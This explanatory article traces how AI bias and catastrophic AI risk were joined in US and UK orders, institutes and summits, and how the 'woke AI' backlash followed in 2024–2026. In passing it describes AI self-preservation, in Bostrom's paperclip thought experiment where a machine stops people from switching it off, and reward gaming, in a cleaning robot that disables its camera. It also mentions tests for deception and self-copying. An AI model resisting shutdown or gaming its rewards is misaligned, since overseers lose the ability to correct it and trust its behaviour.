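# The partisan backlash against joining AI bias and catastrophic AI risk in one agenda, 2024–2026

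## Two kinds of concern about AI and the case for joining them

The two main concerns about artificial intelligence (AI) are that it treats groups of people unfairly and that it could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. From about 2015, some people worried about catastrophe began to raise it alongside unfairness and other present harms, partly to gain allies and respectability. By 2023, governments had put both concerns into the same orders, institutes and summits. The American right then attacked the fairness half as "woke AI". Over the next two years, the US government revoked its main AI order, and both the US and UK governments renamed their AI safety institutes. It is less clear that the association with fairness caused these changes. Deregulation, rivalry with China, distrust of large AI companies and disbelief in the catastrophe are competing explanations.

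AI bias is systematic unfairness in an AI system's outputs towards groups of people, such as those of a particular race or sex. A much-cited example is software that evaluates criminal defendants in the United States, which ProPublica journalists investigated in 2016. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, took up their findings in the *New York Times*. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) recounts her complaint that racial bias in the software led to harsher prison sentences for African-Americans. Policies meant to find and reduce such bias, such as equity assessments and anti-discrimination rules, can be called the fairness agenda.

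Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control. This could happen through misuse, as when someone uses an AI system to help build a biological weapon, or because a system acts against human intentions. The usual illustration of the second route is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Burden and colleagues (2023) retell in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Someone tells a machine far cleverer than any human to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that it could make more by turning the whole Earth into a paperclip factory, and that there would be fewer if people switched it off, so it stops them. The point of this deliberately absurd story is that a machine needs no malice to become dangerous, because staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal. Writers in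 this field call the extinction-level version of catastrophic risk "existential risk", or "x-risk".

AI bias and catastrophic AI risk attracted different people. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, traced much of the concern with advanced AI to the ethical premise that all lives count equally, including future lives, which could far outnumber those of people alive today. Anyone who accepts this may rank even a small chance of extinction above most present injustices. Researchers who worked on existing systems tended to see this concern as speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build. One of them, Andrew Ng, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality behind opposition to racial bias also leads some people to neglect racial bias in favour of the far future.

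Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace the study of bias to work on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science, and concern about catastrophe to control theory and a tight-knit community with mainly utilitarian values. They also suspect that the dispute stems partly from a factual disagreement about how likely anyone is to build an AI that people cannot control.

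By the late 2010s the two camps were usually labeled "near-term" and "long-term", or "AI ethics" and "AI safety". None of these labels fits well. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) pointed out that the time labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. A biased system in use today might entrench inequality for generations, so it would be near-term in its technology but long-term in its effects. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) proposed dropping "long-term", since many forecasts of when AI could rival humans for control had by then shrunk from decades to less than ten years.

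### How "AI safety" widened

At first, "safety" had a narrow meaning in this field. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, challenged scientists to build intelligent systems that would provably keep human-friendly values even as they repeatedly improved themselves. This use of the word did not cover hiring software or self-driving cars. The concern dated back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design still better machines, but it had a poor reputation. Burden and colleagues note that the astronomer Martin Rees put some of its prophets at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and compared their expectations to the Rapture. In 2014, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, praised by Bill Gates and Elon Musk, brought the subject a much larger audience, and a backlash from working AI researchers followed.

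Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed safety in quite a different tone. (Dario Amodei, then at Google, now runs the AI company Anthropic.) The paper focused on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. Its running example was an office cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase on the way. It may also switch off its own camera if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The paper lists five such problems and suggests experiments on each. Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote that discussing accidents did not require extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

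By 2016, the term "AI safety" had widened to cover accidents involving household robots and self-driving cars, but not yet bias by race or sex. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and security, but set it aside as a different class of problem.

David Krueger is a researcher who has long belonged to the community worried about extinction, and he was a founding research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he describes the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 as an effort to legitimise work on existential risk by broadening it to things like "making self-driving cars not crash", and cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. Krueger offers this as his own reading. *Concrete Problems*, published in 2016, gives an intellectual reason for its framing, which is that modern systems allow precise experiments and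 speculation does not. Both explanations can be true, because a field that its neighbours compare to a doomsday cult has good reason to prefer problems it can test, and testing may also be better science.

Bias was added soon afterwards, under the heading of "short-term safety". In *AI and safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2018) quoted a page by an AI safety researcher that listed "undesirable model bias" among the immediate safety risks of machine learning, alongside the poisoning of training data. Ladkin commented that the term might or might not have anything to do with safety as the mailing list's members understood it. Krueger makes a similar complaint from the other side, that "short-term safety" lumped fairness research together with crash prevention, although the two fields were almost entirely separate.

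After ChatGPT arrived in 2022, companies fitted their chatbots with "guardrails", partial fixes meant to reduce lies, bias and hate speech. The Axios article *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* counts these as another meaning of "AI safety".

People concerned with present harms, as well as those who feared catastrophe, stretched the meaning of "safety". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Systemic injustice and human extinction are both later additions to that meaning. They also show organisations concerned with present harms asking for a wide definition. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, urged the government in 2023 to adopt an "expansive" one that included discriminatory hiring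 software and poor labour practices. That year Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued in *Science* that making AI safe also meant protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. People who feared catastrophe wanted the respectability that the word "safety" offered, while those concerned with present harms wanted these to count when governments began funding "safety".

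Early critics of the broad meaning of "safety" mostly objected that it was confusing. John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said after the British summit of 2023 that safety now covered "pretty much all values under the sun". The technology journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace-safety agency also handling discrimination and retaining laid-off workers. Some researchers on catastrophic risk had already adopted narrower terms. Krueger writes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that "alignment" was coined for the hard technical problem of building an AI that people can safely trust not to act against them, and that people took up "AI existential safety" precisely to resist the dilution of "safety".

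"AI safety" has a narrow sense, preventing catastrophe, and a broad one, preventing any harm from AI. A politician who attacks or defends "AI safety" may mean either.

### The argument for bridging

Bridging means deliberately joining the two causes to gain allies, legitimacy or shared policies. The academic case for it began with Baum (2016), who replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to Crawford's charge that the fear of superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum's longer 2018 paper proposed a different division, between everyone who wanted AI to benefit society, whichever harm they feared most, and those who pursued it for its intellectual interest alone. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the split a mistake. They argued that people worried about the far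 future should care about present policies and collaborations, because these could shape what comes later, and that people worried about the present could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

Part of the case for joining the two concerns is technical. Someone auditing a parole system for racial bias and someone checking a far more capable system for hidden aims face the same obstacle: it is hard to tell from a neural network's internals why it produced a given output. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) links transparency, a term from ethics research, with interpretability, a term from safety research. It also links accountability with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems too complex to check step by step. The overlap is only partial, since a test for unequal loan approvals will not reveal whether a model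 can help design a pathogen.

Policy offers more room for agreement. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People who make such an agreement settle what to do without settling why, as the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. For AI, Stix and Maas suggested norms for publishing research that could be misused, rules on military uses, measures against disinformation, and limits on technology that manipulates or monitors citizens. One person might support a publication norm to protect vulnerable people from abuse, and another might support it to prevent the release of dangerously advanced systems. Baum added that laws on present-day AI would train lawyers and officials who could later handle harder cases.

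The case for joining the two concerns assumed that a community acting as a united front has much more influence on policymakers than a set of subgroups, an assumption Stix and Maas state openly. They support it with three historical cases. Nanotechnology researchers feuded publicly in 2003 and, by their account, missed a chance to promote responsible development. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for recombinant DNA, and scientists united in opposing missile defences helped prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Three selected cases cannot establish a rule, and the successful coalitions had narrow, concrete aims, which a joint front on everything from hiring software to extinction would not have.

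The last argument for joining the two concerns answers the charge that catastrophic risk is science fiction, and it is the most plainly tactical. Baum advised people who wanted AI researchers to care about society to start with near-term issues, naming discrimination first, because such issues are "relatively easy to sell" and do not depend on speculative machines. Baum argued that researchers who became concerned about today's problems would keep that habit when advanced systems arrived, and that some of those drawn in by bias might come to care about future generations as well.

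The evidence so far weakly suggests that talk of extinction has helped the fairness side, although many of its members thought it took attention and money from people already suffering harm. Häggström, whose sympathies lie mostly with the catastrophe side, cites two preliminary studies. One found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose during 2023, after two open letters had put extinction in the headlines. The other was an experiment in which people who first read about catastrophic risk then showed more support for tackling ethics problems. Bristow and colleagues report a separate complaint, which is harder to test, that talk of existential risk serves AI companies because it advertises their products as powerful and may bring rules that burden smaller rivals. Even so, some positions have softened. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*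 (2025) sets out how a group devoted to present harms can take long-term risks seriously while objecting to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives.

The advocates of bridging knew that it had weaknesses. Stix and Maas wrote that an agreement reached without settling the reasons for it may break without warning when a new question comes up, and that a careless one may settle on phrases like "responsible AI" that commit nobody to anything. They foresaw that "political moods" might shift against regulation, and concluded that the two camps should unite quickly. Bristow and colleagues, writing in September 2024, thought partisan politics had not yet fully taken over the debate but feared that it would, and they too blamed the perceived split. In both papers the danger comes from division, and neither discusses the possibility that a political party that dislikes one cause might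 turn against the other because the two are allied.

### A word, an institution, a coalition

Joining the causes can mean at least three different things, and they need not go together.

The two concerns can share a term, which requires no cooperation. The researcher's 2018 page listed bias under "safety" when hardly anyone worked on both. They can also share an institution, meaning a single law, agency or summit that covers both. Bristow and colleagues recommended this, with separate teams inside one institution, each with its own priorities. Or they can share a political coalition, in which people who care about one cause use their effort and goodwill to support the other. Stix and Maas wanted a limited version of this, with cooperation on individual policies, and said explicitly that the communities should not fully merge.

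Bundling is the broader term for putting bias and catastrophic risk under one law, institution, document or name, whatever the motive. A civil servant who lists every known AI harm in one document has bundled them without trying to bridge anything. The difference matters when assigning blame. If a hostile government closes an office because its name sounds progressive, the problem is the shared name, and changing it might help. If it closes the office over the staff's work on bias, the problem is the mandate. If it distrusts the people involved because of their donors or past alliances, neither a new name nor a narrower mandate will help much.

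Critics used the label "woke", which began in African-American speech, where it meant alert to racial injustice. By the early 2020s, American conservatives were using it as an insult for progressive views on race, sex and history that they thought institutions were forcing on everyone else. "Woke AI" is a derogatory term for AI systems and policies accused of imposing such views.

The main events ran as follows.

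- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which covers both AI bias and catastrophic risk.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 on returning to office.
- February 2025: Governments meet at the Paris AI summit, and Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- June and July 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Trump signs an order against "woke AI" in the federal government.
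- November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress, with control to pass to them in January 2027.

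## How governments put both concerns into the same orders and institutes

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials that can use powers Congress has already granted but cannot create new ones. The 36-page order set out eight principles, with safety and security first and equity and civil rights fourth. The other six concerned competition, workers, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and leadership abroad. The order also addressed visas for AI specialists and unwanted robocalls.

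### Executive Order 14110, part by part

The order imposed its firmest duty on companies building the largest models. Section 4 told the Secretary of Commerce to make them report what training they were doing or planning, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Companies did not have to pass the tests or wait for permission to release a model. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on testing, they had to report results only from tests they had run.

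The duty covered "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health. The order gives three examples of such dangers: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The order provisionally applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those too. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in just under twelve days.

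The bioweapons provisions mostly concerned laboratories and only partly AI models. Homeland Security had to assess whether AI could help someone make bioweapons, and the Pentagon had to commission a study from the National Academies. The most practical measure dealt with companies that sell made-to-order DNA, from which an attacker might buy the pieces of a pathogen. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders and customers, and agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it. The DNA companies had no direct legal duty to follow the framework, but they could lose customers if they didn't.

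Section 7, on equity and civil rights, placed almost no requirements on AI developers. It directed the Attorney General to coordinate the enforcement of existing civil rights laws in cases involving AI, and to report within a year on the use of AI in sentencing, parole, policing and prisons. The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring software, and the housing department had to publish guidance on tenant-screening software. Biden only encouraged two financial regulators to have the firms they oversee check their lending models for bias.

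Sections 4 and 7 never refer to each other. Within section 4, the company reports depended on NIST's testing guidance, and the condition on research grants depended on the DNA screening framework. Section 7 relied on section 10, which set rules for the government's own AI, and on an earlier Biden order on racial equity. Biden could have deleted either section 7 or the reporting duty and DNA screening without affecting the other.

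The order also linked the two concerns more loosely. Its fourth principle, which covered the whole order, was that AI policies "must be consistent with my Administration's dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". Its definition of red-teaming included the search for "discriminatory outputs", so NIST could in theory have written bias tests into the guidance that companies had to follow. Until NIST issued that guidance, the test results companies had to report concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. A new White House AI Council included both the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the Gender Policy Council. A hostile reader could find equity in every part of the order, even though the requirements in section 4 did not depend on it.

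### Two institutes and a list of twelve risks

On 1 November, while in London for Britain's AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which would sit inside NIST. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would develop ways to evaluate and reduce "dangerous capabilities". It would also write technical guidance for regulators on watermarking, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy, and help build a workforce for trustworthy AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) had a narrower emphasis. It singled out the evaluation of the most advanced models and left discrimination off its list of specific tasks. Under either description, the same institute would address both bias and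 bioweapons through testing and guidance, though work on one did not need results from the other.

NIST's generative AI profile joined the two concerns more visibly. In section 4 of his order, Biden had asked for a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023 that already treated fairness as part of trustworthy AI. So bias entered the order's safety section through a document older than the order. The result, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled as a profile for generative AI, lists twelve risks:

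1. information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. confabulation, meaning confident falsehoods
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. data privacy
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias or homogenization
7. human-AI configuration, such as over-reliance on a system
8. information integrity
9. information security
10. intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
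12. value chain and component integration, such as untraceable third-party data

The list is alphabetical, so putting weapons first implies no ranking. The profile covers only part of catastrophic risk, because NIST limited it to risks with existing evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. That excludes most of what people mean by losing control of AI. Even on weapons, NIST expressed little alarm, citing studies in which the language models of the time gave would-be attackers little more help than a search engine.

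NIST could keep the subjects separate when its task was narrow. On 26 July 2024, the day after its review board approved the profile, NIST released draft guidance under the same order on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. The draft covered only risks to security, the economy, and public health or safety.

A Conservative government launched Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) on 2 November 2023, so the institute's breadth cannot simply reflect the priorities of American Democrats. The UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described a range of risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, which it called the most unlikely but extreme risk. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four priorities for testing: dual-use capabilities, including help with cybercrime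 and with biological or chemical science; societal impacts, including biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination; the strength of safeguards; and loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

UK AISI limited itself to the most advanced systems, whichever harm was at issue. A biased chatbot built on a leading model fell within its remit, while a simple scoring program that rejected benefit claimants probably did not. It was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* later explained that it had set priorities among its initial topics and would test models before release where it could add most value. (In February 2025 a minister told the UK Parliament, when renaming the institute, that its work did not centre on bias.)

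### An order instead of a law

A president can revoke an earlier president's executive order alone, on the first day in office, while repealing a statute takes votes in both houses of Congress. According to the note on Executive Order 14110 in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, Trump revoked the order with one lettered line in a longer order. He could have kept the DNA screening and struck out section 7, but someone would have had to go through the text and choose what to keep.

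The White House knew that an order had limits, and Harris called for legislation in her London speech. But Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023) had pointed out that Congress had little time left that year to pass any, and that the White House could move faster. The faster route also had a political drawback, because a bill's sponsors have to count votes and so find out early which provisions the other party will not accept. Biden needed no Republican votes for either half of his order, so he did not have to find this out.

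US AISI had no statute of its own either. In October 2024, leading AI companies asked Congress to write the institute into law. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) replied that Congress had neither created the institute nor appropriated money for it, and that the industry was trying to capture its own regulator. The Commerce Department set up the institute after Biden's order, to help carry it out. The conservative magazine traced the institute to the order itself, though section 4 gives the work to Commerce and NIST and doesn't mention an institute. Because no law fixed the institute's name or purpose, it was easy to rename or redirect.

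On paper, revoking the whole order would also remove more of its protection against catastrophic risk than of its protection for civil rights. Section 7 mostly coordinated the enforcement of laws such as the Fair Housing Act, which would remain in force without it. The Defense Production Act would remain too, but it doesn't mention AI models. The duty to report on them came from Biden's decision to use the act for that purpose, so it would end with the order.

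### The dispute over "AI safety" in March 2024

On 5 March 2024, a committee of outside experts that advises the White House on AI held a panel on what "AI safety" should include. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported the argument for the news site Semafor three days later. Google's Gemini image generator had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black, and conservatives were already talking about "woke AI".

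Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning for more than a decade that AI could kill everyone, wanted separate names for preventing that and for making banks' AI systems lend fairly, because he thought different problems need different thinking. He also said that most people working on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and guessed that they were widening the term "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, asked more mildly for precision, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

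Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, called the confusion of terms deliberate and "totally absurd". He said it helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion), who were good at navigating bureaucracies. Solana accepted the distinction Yudkowsky wanted but showed contempt only for the DEI side.

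An unnamed attendee at the panel raised the most practical objection, which was that the broad definition grouped inherently political matters, such as content moderation, with non-political ones, such as preventing bioweapons. The attendee warned that conservatives would come to see "AI safety" as another name for "woke AI". This was ten months before Trump returned to office, so at least one person close to the White House's advisers saw the risk early enough to act.

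Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the AI Bill of Rights, disagreed with the premise. She said that academic researchers, and then "trust and safety" teams at technology companies, had started the work on safe algorithms, and that this work had always defined safety broadly. On this view, Britain had tried to narrow the term, and Harris's London speech had restored its broader meaning. Nelson said the American definition covered young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly, and the surveillance of workers, for example, and that all of these issues had some bipartisan support.

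Nelson is right that researchers were studying discriminatory software well before 2023, but probably wrong about how the phrase "AI safety" was used. Although companies had long used "trust and safety" for policing abuse on their platforms, Yampolskiy and Fox used "safety" about a decade before 2023 to mean keeping self-improving machines friendly to humans, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* explicitly set fairness aside in 2016. Albergotti likewise wrote that for most of the previous decade "AI safety" had belonged to a small group worried about catastrophe, while people working on bias considered themselves part of another field. These sources agree, but a few papers and a journalist's summary cannot establish how everyone used the phrase. Britain had narrowed the range of AI systems it considered, but it had not excluded social harms. The founding paper of its institute listed bias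 and discrimination among the things to test.

The claim of bipartisan support is harder to assess, because Nelson's examples leave out the contested issue. Harris used different examples in the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023): a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a public that can no longer tell fact from fiction. Republicans might well support action on fraud against the elderly, but that is little evidence that they would support action on racial bias or misinformation, the subjects that fed the "woke AI" charge.

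The limited evidence on the fairness agenda itself suggests that its support came from one party. On 11 October 2023, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2023) published a letter urging Biden to put the AI Bill of Rights into his coming executive order. All sixteen lawmakers who signed were Democrats. This is some evidence against the idea that the broad definition had cross-party support, though perhaps no Republican was asked to sign, and one letter does not show what Congress as a whole thought.

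### Who joined the two concerns?

Civil rights groups lobbied openly for the fairness half of the order. The American Civil Liberties Union wrote to Harris on 3 August 2023 in *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights demanded a day later, in *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public from Harms of AI* (2023), that Biden make the AI Bill of Rights binding on federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients. Nelson became an adviser to the Leadership Conference's new technology centre that September, as The Conversation's *Biden's executive order puts civil rights in the middle* noted. The groups got part of what they wanted in Section 10, which drew on the AI Bill of Rights for the minimum practices that agencies would have to follow when their own AI affected people's rights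 or safety.

The catastrophic-risk half of the order also had contributors, though they were less public. The Senate Commerce Committee published a hostile letter to the research organisation RAND, which cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. According to the letter, the order also contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had earlier made to Congress. Republican Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that AI fellows placed in federal agencies were serving their organisations' funders. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports Cruz's complaint but cautions that officials' past ties to a think tank do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated the officials' views.

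Nothing in these letters and complaints shows catastrophic-risk advocates lobbying for section 7 or signing a joint letter with civil rights groups, as one would expect if they had been bridging, though private bargains leave few traces. The documents show two groups each asking for their own provisions, and a White House that accepted both and added material on visas, workers and much else, as governments ordinarily do when they write a large order. Some of the people involved were used to assembling coalitions, however. When Elizabeth Kelly became the first director of US AISI, the U.S. Department of Commerce published a tribute from the president's economic adviser, who called her a key contributor to the order's design and praised her work building "broad coalitions of stakeholders" on technology and financial regulation.

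Vice President Harris's office provided the clearest case of deliberately joining the two concerns. In London, Harris proposed that AI safety should mean addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and vulnerable groups. A White House official explained the purpose in a background note, which Bilbassy-Charters (2023) shared with other reporters in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*. According to the official, many voices wanted governments to focus overwhelmingly on catastrophe, and Harris was using the trip to argue that bias, discrimination and misinformation also needed action.

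Harris did almost the reverse of the bridging that Baum had recommended, in which people worried about the far future would use present harms to get attention for their concerns. By November 2023 catastrophic risk was prominent enough to have a world summit devoted to it, and Harris was using that prominence to draw attention to present harms. Yudkowsky was therefore partly right about where the pressure to widen the term came from, but his guess about the motive doesn't fit Harris well. She called the catastrophic threats profound and said they needed global action, and the order she was promoting placed its firmest duties on the companies that might cause a catastrophe.

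## How the "woke AI" charge reached safety policy in 2023 and 2024

When the attendee at the March 2024 panel warned that conservatives would come to see "AI safety" as "woke AI", the label was already more than a year old. It grew out of complaints about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Elon Musk made an early complaint that December, tweeting that "the danger of training AI to be woke — in other words, lie — is deadly" (quoted in The Daily Beast's *Why Woke Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*).

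Users soon began looking for "woke" answers from ChatGPT. In early 2023, according to Fortune (2023), it refused to write a poem praising Donald Trump, saying it could give only neutral and informative answers, but wrote one praising Joe Biden. A journalist at the conservative *Washington Free Beacon* found that it said it would not utter a racial slur even to save millions of people from a nuclear bomb. Musk replied, "Concerning." That August, the *Guardian* (2023) reported that Christopher Rufo, the activist generally credited with rallying the American right against critical race theory in schools, had told his followers that "woke AI" was an urgent threat.

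At this stage the target was the behaviour of chatbots. OpenAI treated the complaint as a fault in its product and promised in a February 2023 blog post to reduce "both glaring and subtle biases". In *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose later described the quarrel as an extension of the earlier fight over what Facebook and Twitter should take down. The quarrel eventually led to a policy that was also about chatbots. A July 2025 order told federal AI contractors to remove "ideological agendas" from their models, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

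Florida governor Ron DeSantis, then running for the Republican presidential nomination, used the complaint to argue against regulation. In July 2023 he told voters in Osceola, Iowa, that much of the big AI companies' data was "more woke", according to Florida Politics (2023). Three weeks later he told a conservative conference in Atlanta that the three most popular AI companies used "woke data sets" and wanted regulation "to protect them from competition". Bloomberg's *AI Regulations Would Enrich China, Limit Competition, DeSantis Says* (2023) reported that he also thought regulation would entrench the biased models and help China.

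Although DeSantis called chatbots woke and distrusted the companies that made them, he did not dismiss the fear of losing control of AI. On both occasions he said he did not want computers to overtake humanity, and in Iowa he said he would be willing to put guardrails in place. He may have had jobs in mind as much as extinction, since he also talked about AI displacing people.

### From chatbots to Biden's order

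In December 2023, a little over a month after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Trump promised to cancel it and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. His complaint was still about speech, but the order also contained the government's main measures against catastrophic risk, including DNA screening and company test reports. His promise threatened those measures whether or not he objected to them.

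In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black founding fathers, female founding fathers and Black Nazis, and Google soon stopped it from generating images of people. Axios explained that this kind of failure can happen when a company worries that its image generator will show only white people as professionals and adds a correction. If the correction is too strong and ignores history, the generator also applies it to the signers of the Declaration of Independence.

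Gemini was a better example for the critics than the missing Trump poem, which might have been a quirk. Google had tried to reduce one kind of AI bias and had produced false history. The critics were again attacking a product, and catastrophic-risk work had no part in the fault, but they could now blame the company's fairness work for it.

Some critics also blamed Biden. Brian Chau, who runs the group Alliance for the Future, argued in *Trump's AI vision*, a column in The Blaze written after the November 2024 election, that Biden's order had influenced Google and that Google had openly said it was following the order's requirements. But Chau himself traces the techniques behind Gemini to a paper Google published in early 2023, months before Biden signed the order, and the order placed almost no fairness requirements on AI developers. At most it may have encouraged Google to continue what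 it was already doing.

Musk was trying to change what "AI safety" meant. In a 2024 talk at the Milken Institute, quoted by Axios, he said that AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth was politically incorrect. Axios described this as an effort to rebrand safety as the removal of guardrails against offensive speech. Musk was attacking chatbot behaviour and the fairness work behind it, but he still used the language of catastrophic risk. He had praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* ten years earlier, and in a 2022 tweet he had called woke training "deadly". In his view, a company that trains a model to avoid offence is training it to deceive, and a powerful system that deceives people is dangerous. This argument treats every such guardrail as a lie, which is hard to defend when a model openly declines a request, such as one to write a poem.

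In July 2024 the Republican Party put the charge into its platform. MeriTalk quotes the promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". Of these two reasons for repeal, only the one about left-wing ideas concerns the fairness agenda. A Republican could want to repeal the order solely because it hindered innovation. The sentence does not mention catastrophic risk.

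### The bill to authorise the US AI Safety Institute

On 31 July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee considered the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given US AISI the statutory basis it lacked. The committee's Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell, wrote the bill, and four Republicans co-sponsored it: Todd Young of Indiana, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed it that week, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy.

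The bill was mild, giving the institute's director no new enforcement powers. The institute would have helped companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI systems, using information that was public or that companies chose to share. A separate programme of testbeds would have examined AI systems under controlled conditions for security weaknesses and dangerous capabilities.

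Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, tried to stop it in several ways.

- He filed a replacement for the whole bill. According to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024), it would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's order, the AI Bill of Rights and similar documents, and required Congress to approve any major AI rule from the Commerce Department.
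- He tried to remove the provision establishing the institute.
- He tried to bar the president from regulating or overseeing the AI sector "unless explicitly authorized by an Act of Congress", as DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) reported.

All three failed. The moratorium had no co-sponsor, and Axios later wrote that no other senator supported it. DLA Piper, a law firm, says the committee defeated Republican amendments to that day's AI bills mostly along party lines, so other Republicans probably sided with Cruz on some of the others. The committee then approved the bill by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024), so there is no record of how each senator voted. Eight days later, *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, promoted the bill to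 Tennesseans as a way to keep America ahead in AI and listed the authorisation of US AISI among its achievements. Blackburn evidently did not expect the institute's name to embarrass her with conservative voters.

### What the accepted amendment would have prohibited

Cruz won one important change, also by voice vote, but journalists described it differently. IT Brew (2024) reported that it barred generative AI from promoting the idea that certain people or the United States are racist. MeriTalk described a statement telling agencies that their AI policies should not claim that one race is superior or that the country is fundamentally racist. Transformer quoted clauses against equitable design and reported that several of Cruz's amendments had passed. The amendment would censor chatbots if IT Brew's account is correct, but would be largely symbolic under MeriTalk's.

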